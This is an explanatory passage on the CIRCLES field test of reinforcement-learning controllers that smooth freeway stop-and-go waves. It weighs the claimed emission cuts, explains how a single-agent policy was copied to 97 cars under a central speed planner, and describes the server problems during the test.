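*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists, in its summary of earlier work, a 12 to 16 percent reduction in carbon dioxide from the learned controllers' field data. That is hard to accept as the effect on all traffic. Using nine weeks of data from the same highway, the paper itself estimates that smoothing every passenger car's trip would cut those cars' emissions by 9.8 to 14.1 percent, depending on the lane. The calculation keeps each trip's travel time the same and lets a car fall at most a tenth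 of a mile behind its original position. This estimate is not a strict upper limit, and the two figures use different fuel models, but controlling a few cars in a hundred is unlikely to have cut emissions as much as smoothing every trip would. The 12 to 16 percent figure may apply only to vehicles near the test cars.

Ji and colleagues also point out that absorbing a wave can be difficult in practice. It can take a gap of up to 0.2 miles, and in earlier field experiments other drivers cut into large gaps or followed too closely behind the car that opened them.

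### Did these cars learn together?

The CIRCLES controller learned as a single agent, the only automated car in its simulation. The simulated human drivers followed a fixed formula that did not change as the car learned. The team then copied the finished controller to 97 cars and did not let it learn on the road, so the test avoided non-stationarity and did not show how to handle it.

The test does show that a policy trained alone can run in many cars at once in real traffic. That was not guaranteed, because a test car could meet waves that other test cars had already changed. In simulation, the researchers had placed several automated cars in one line of traffic, and the waves became weaker from one automated car to the next. Wave smoothing is also an easy case for copies of one policy, because cars help one another when they all leave larger gaps and avoid sudden braking, whereas two cars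 at a junction have to do different things.

The cars had one indirect link, since each car's reports went into the server's speed plan, which affected the targets for the others. Coordination therefore came from a central planner designed by the team, and the learned policy only decided how to follow the planner's targets. The targets were not prescriptive in the sense of J3216, because the controller could depart from them, though doing so lowered its reward.

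The server was also a weak point. It was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all because the queries had become too demanding. By Friday the team was storing and reusing the answers, which made the queries more than 100 times faster. Despite Thursday's server problems, Lee and colleagues credit better communication and drivers' growing comfort for the higher use of the controllers that day. The large files caused less trouble because the cars uploaded their recordings and received software updates over Wi-Fi in the parking lot.

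No larger road trial of cars that learned to drive together appears to have been published by early December 2026. In Ji and colleagues' table of representative wave-smoothing methods, the CIRCLES test is the only field test that controlled more than one vehicle. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (2026) does cite a deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning on public roads, but the learned policies there set variable speed limits for a stretch of road, and drivers decide how closely to follow them.
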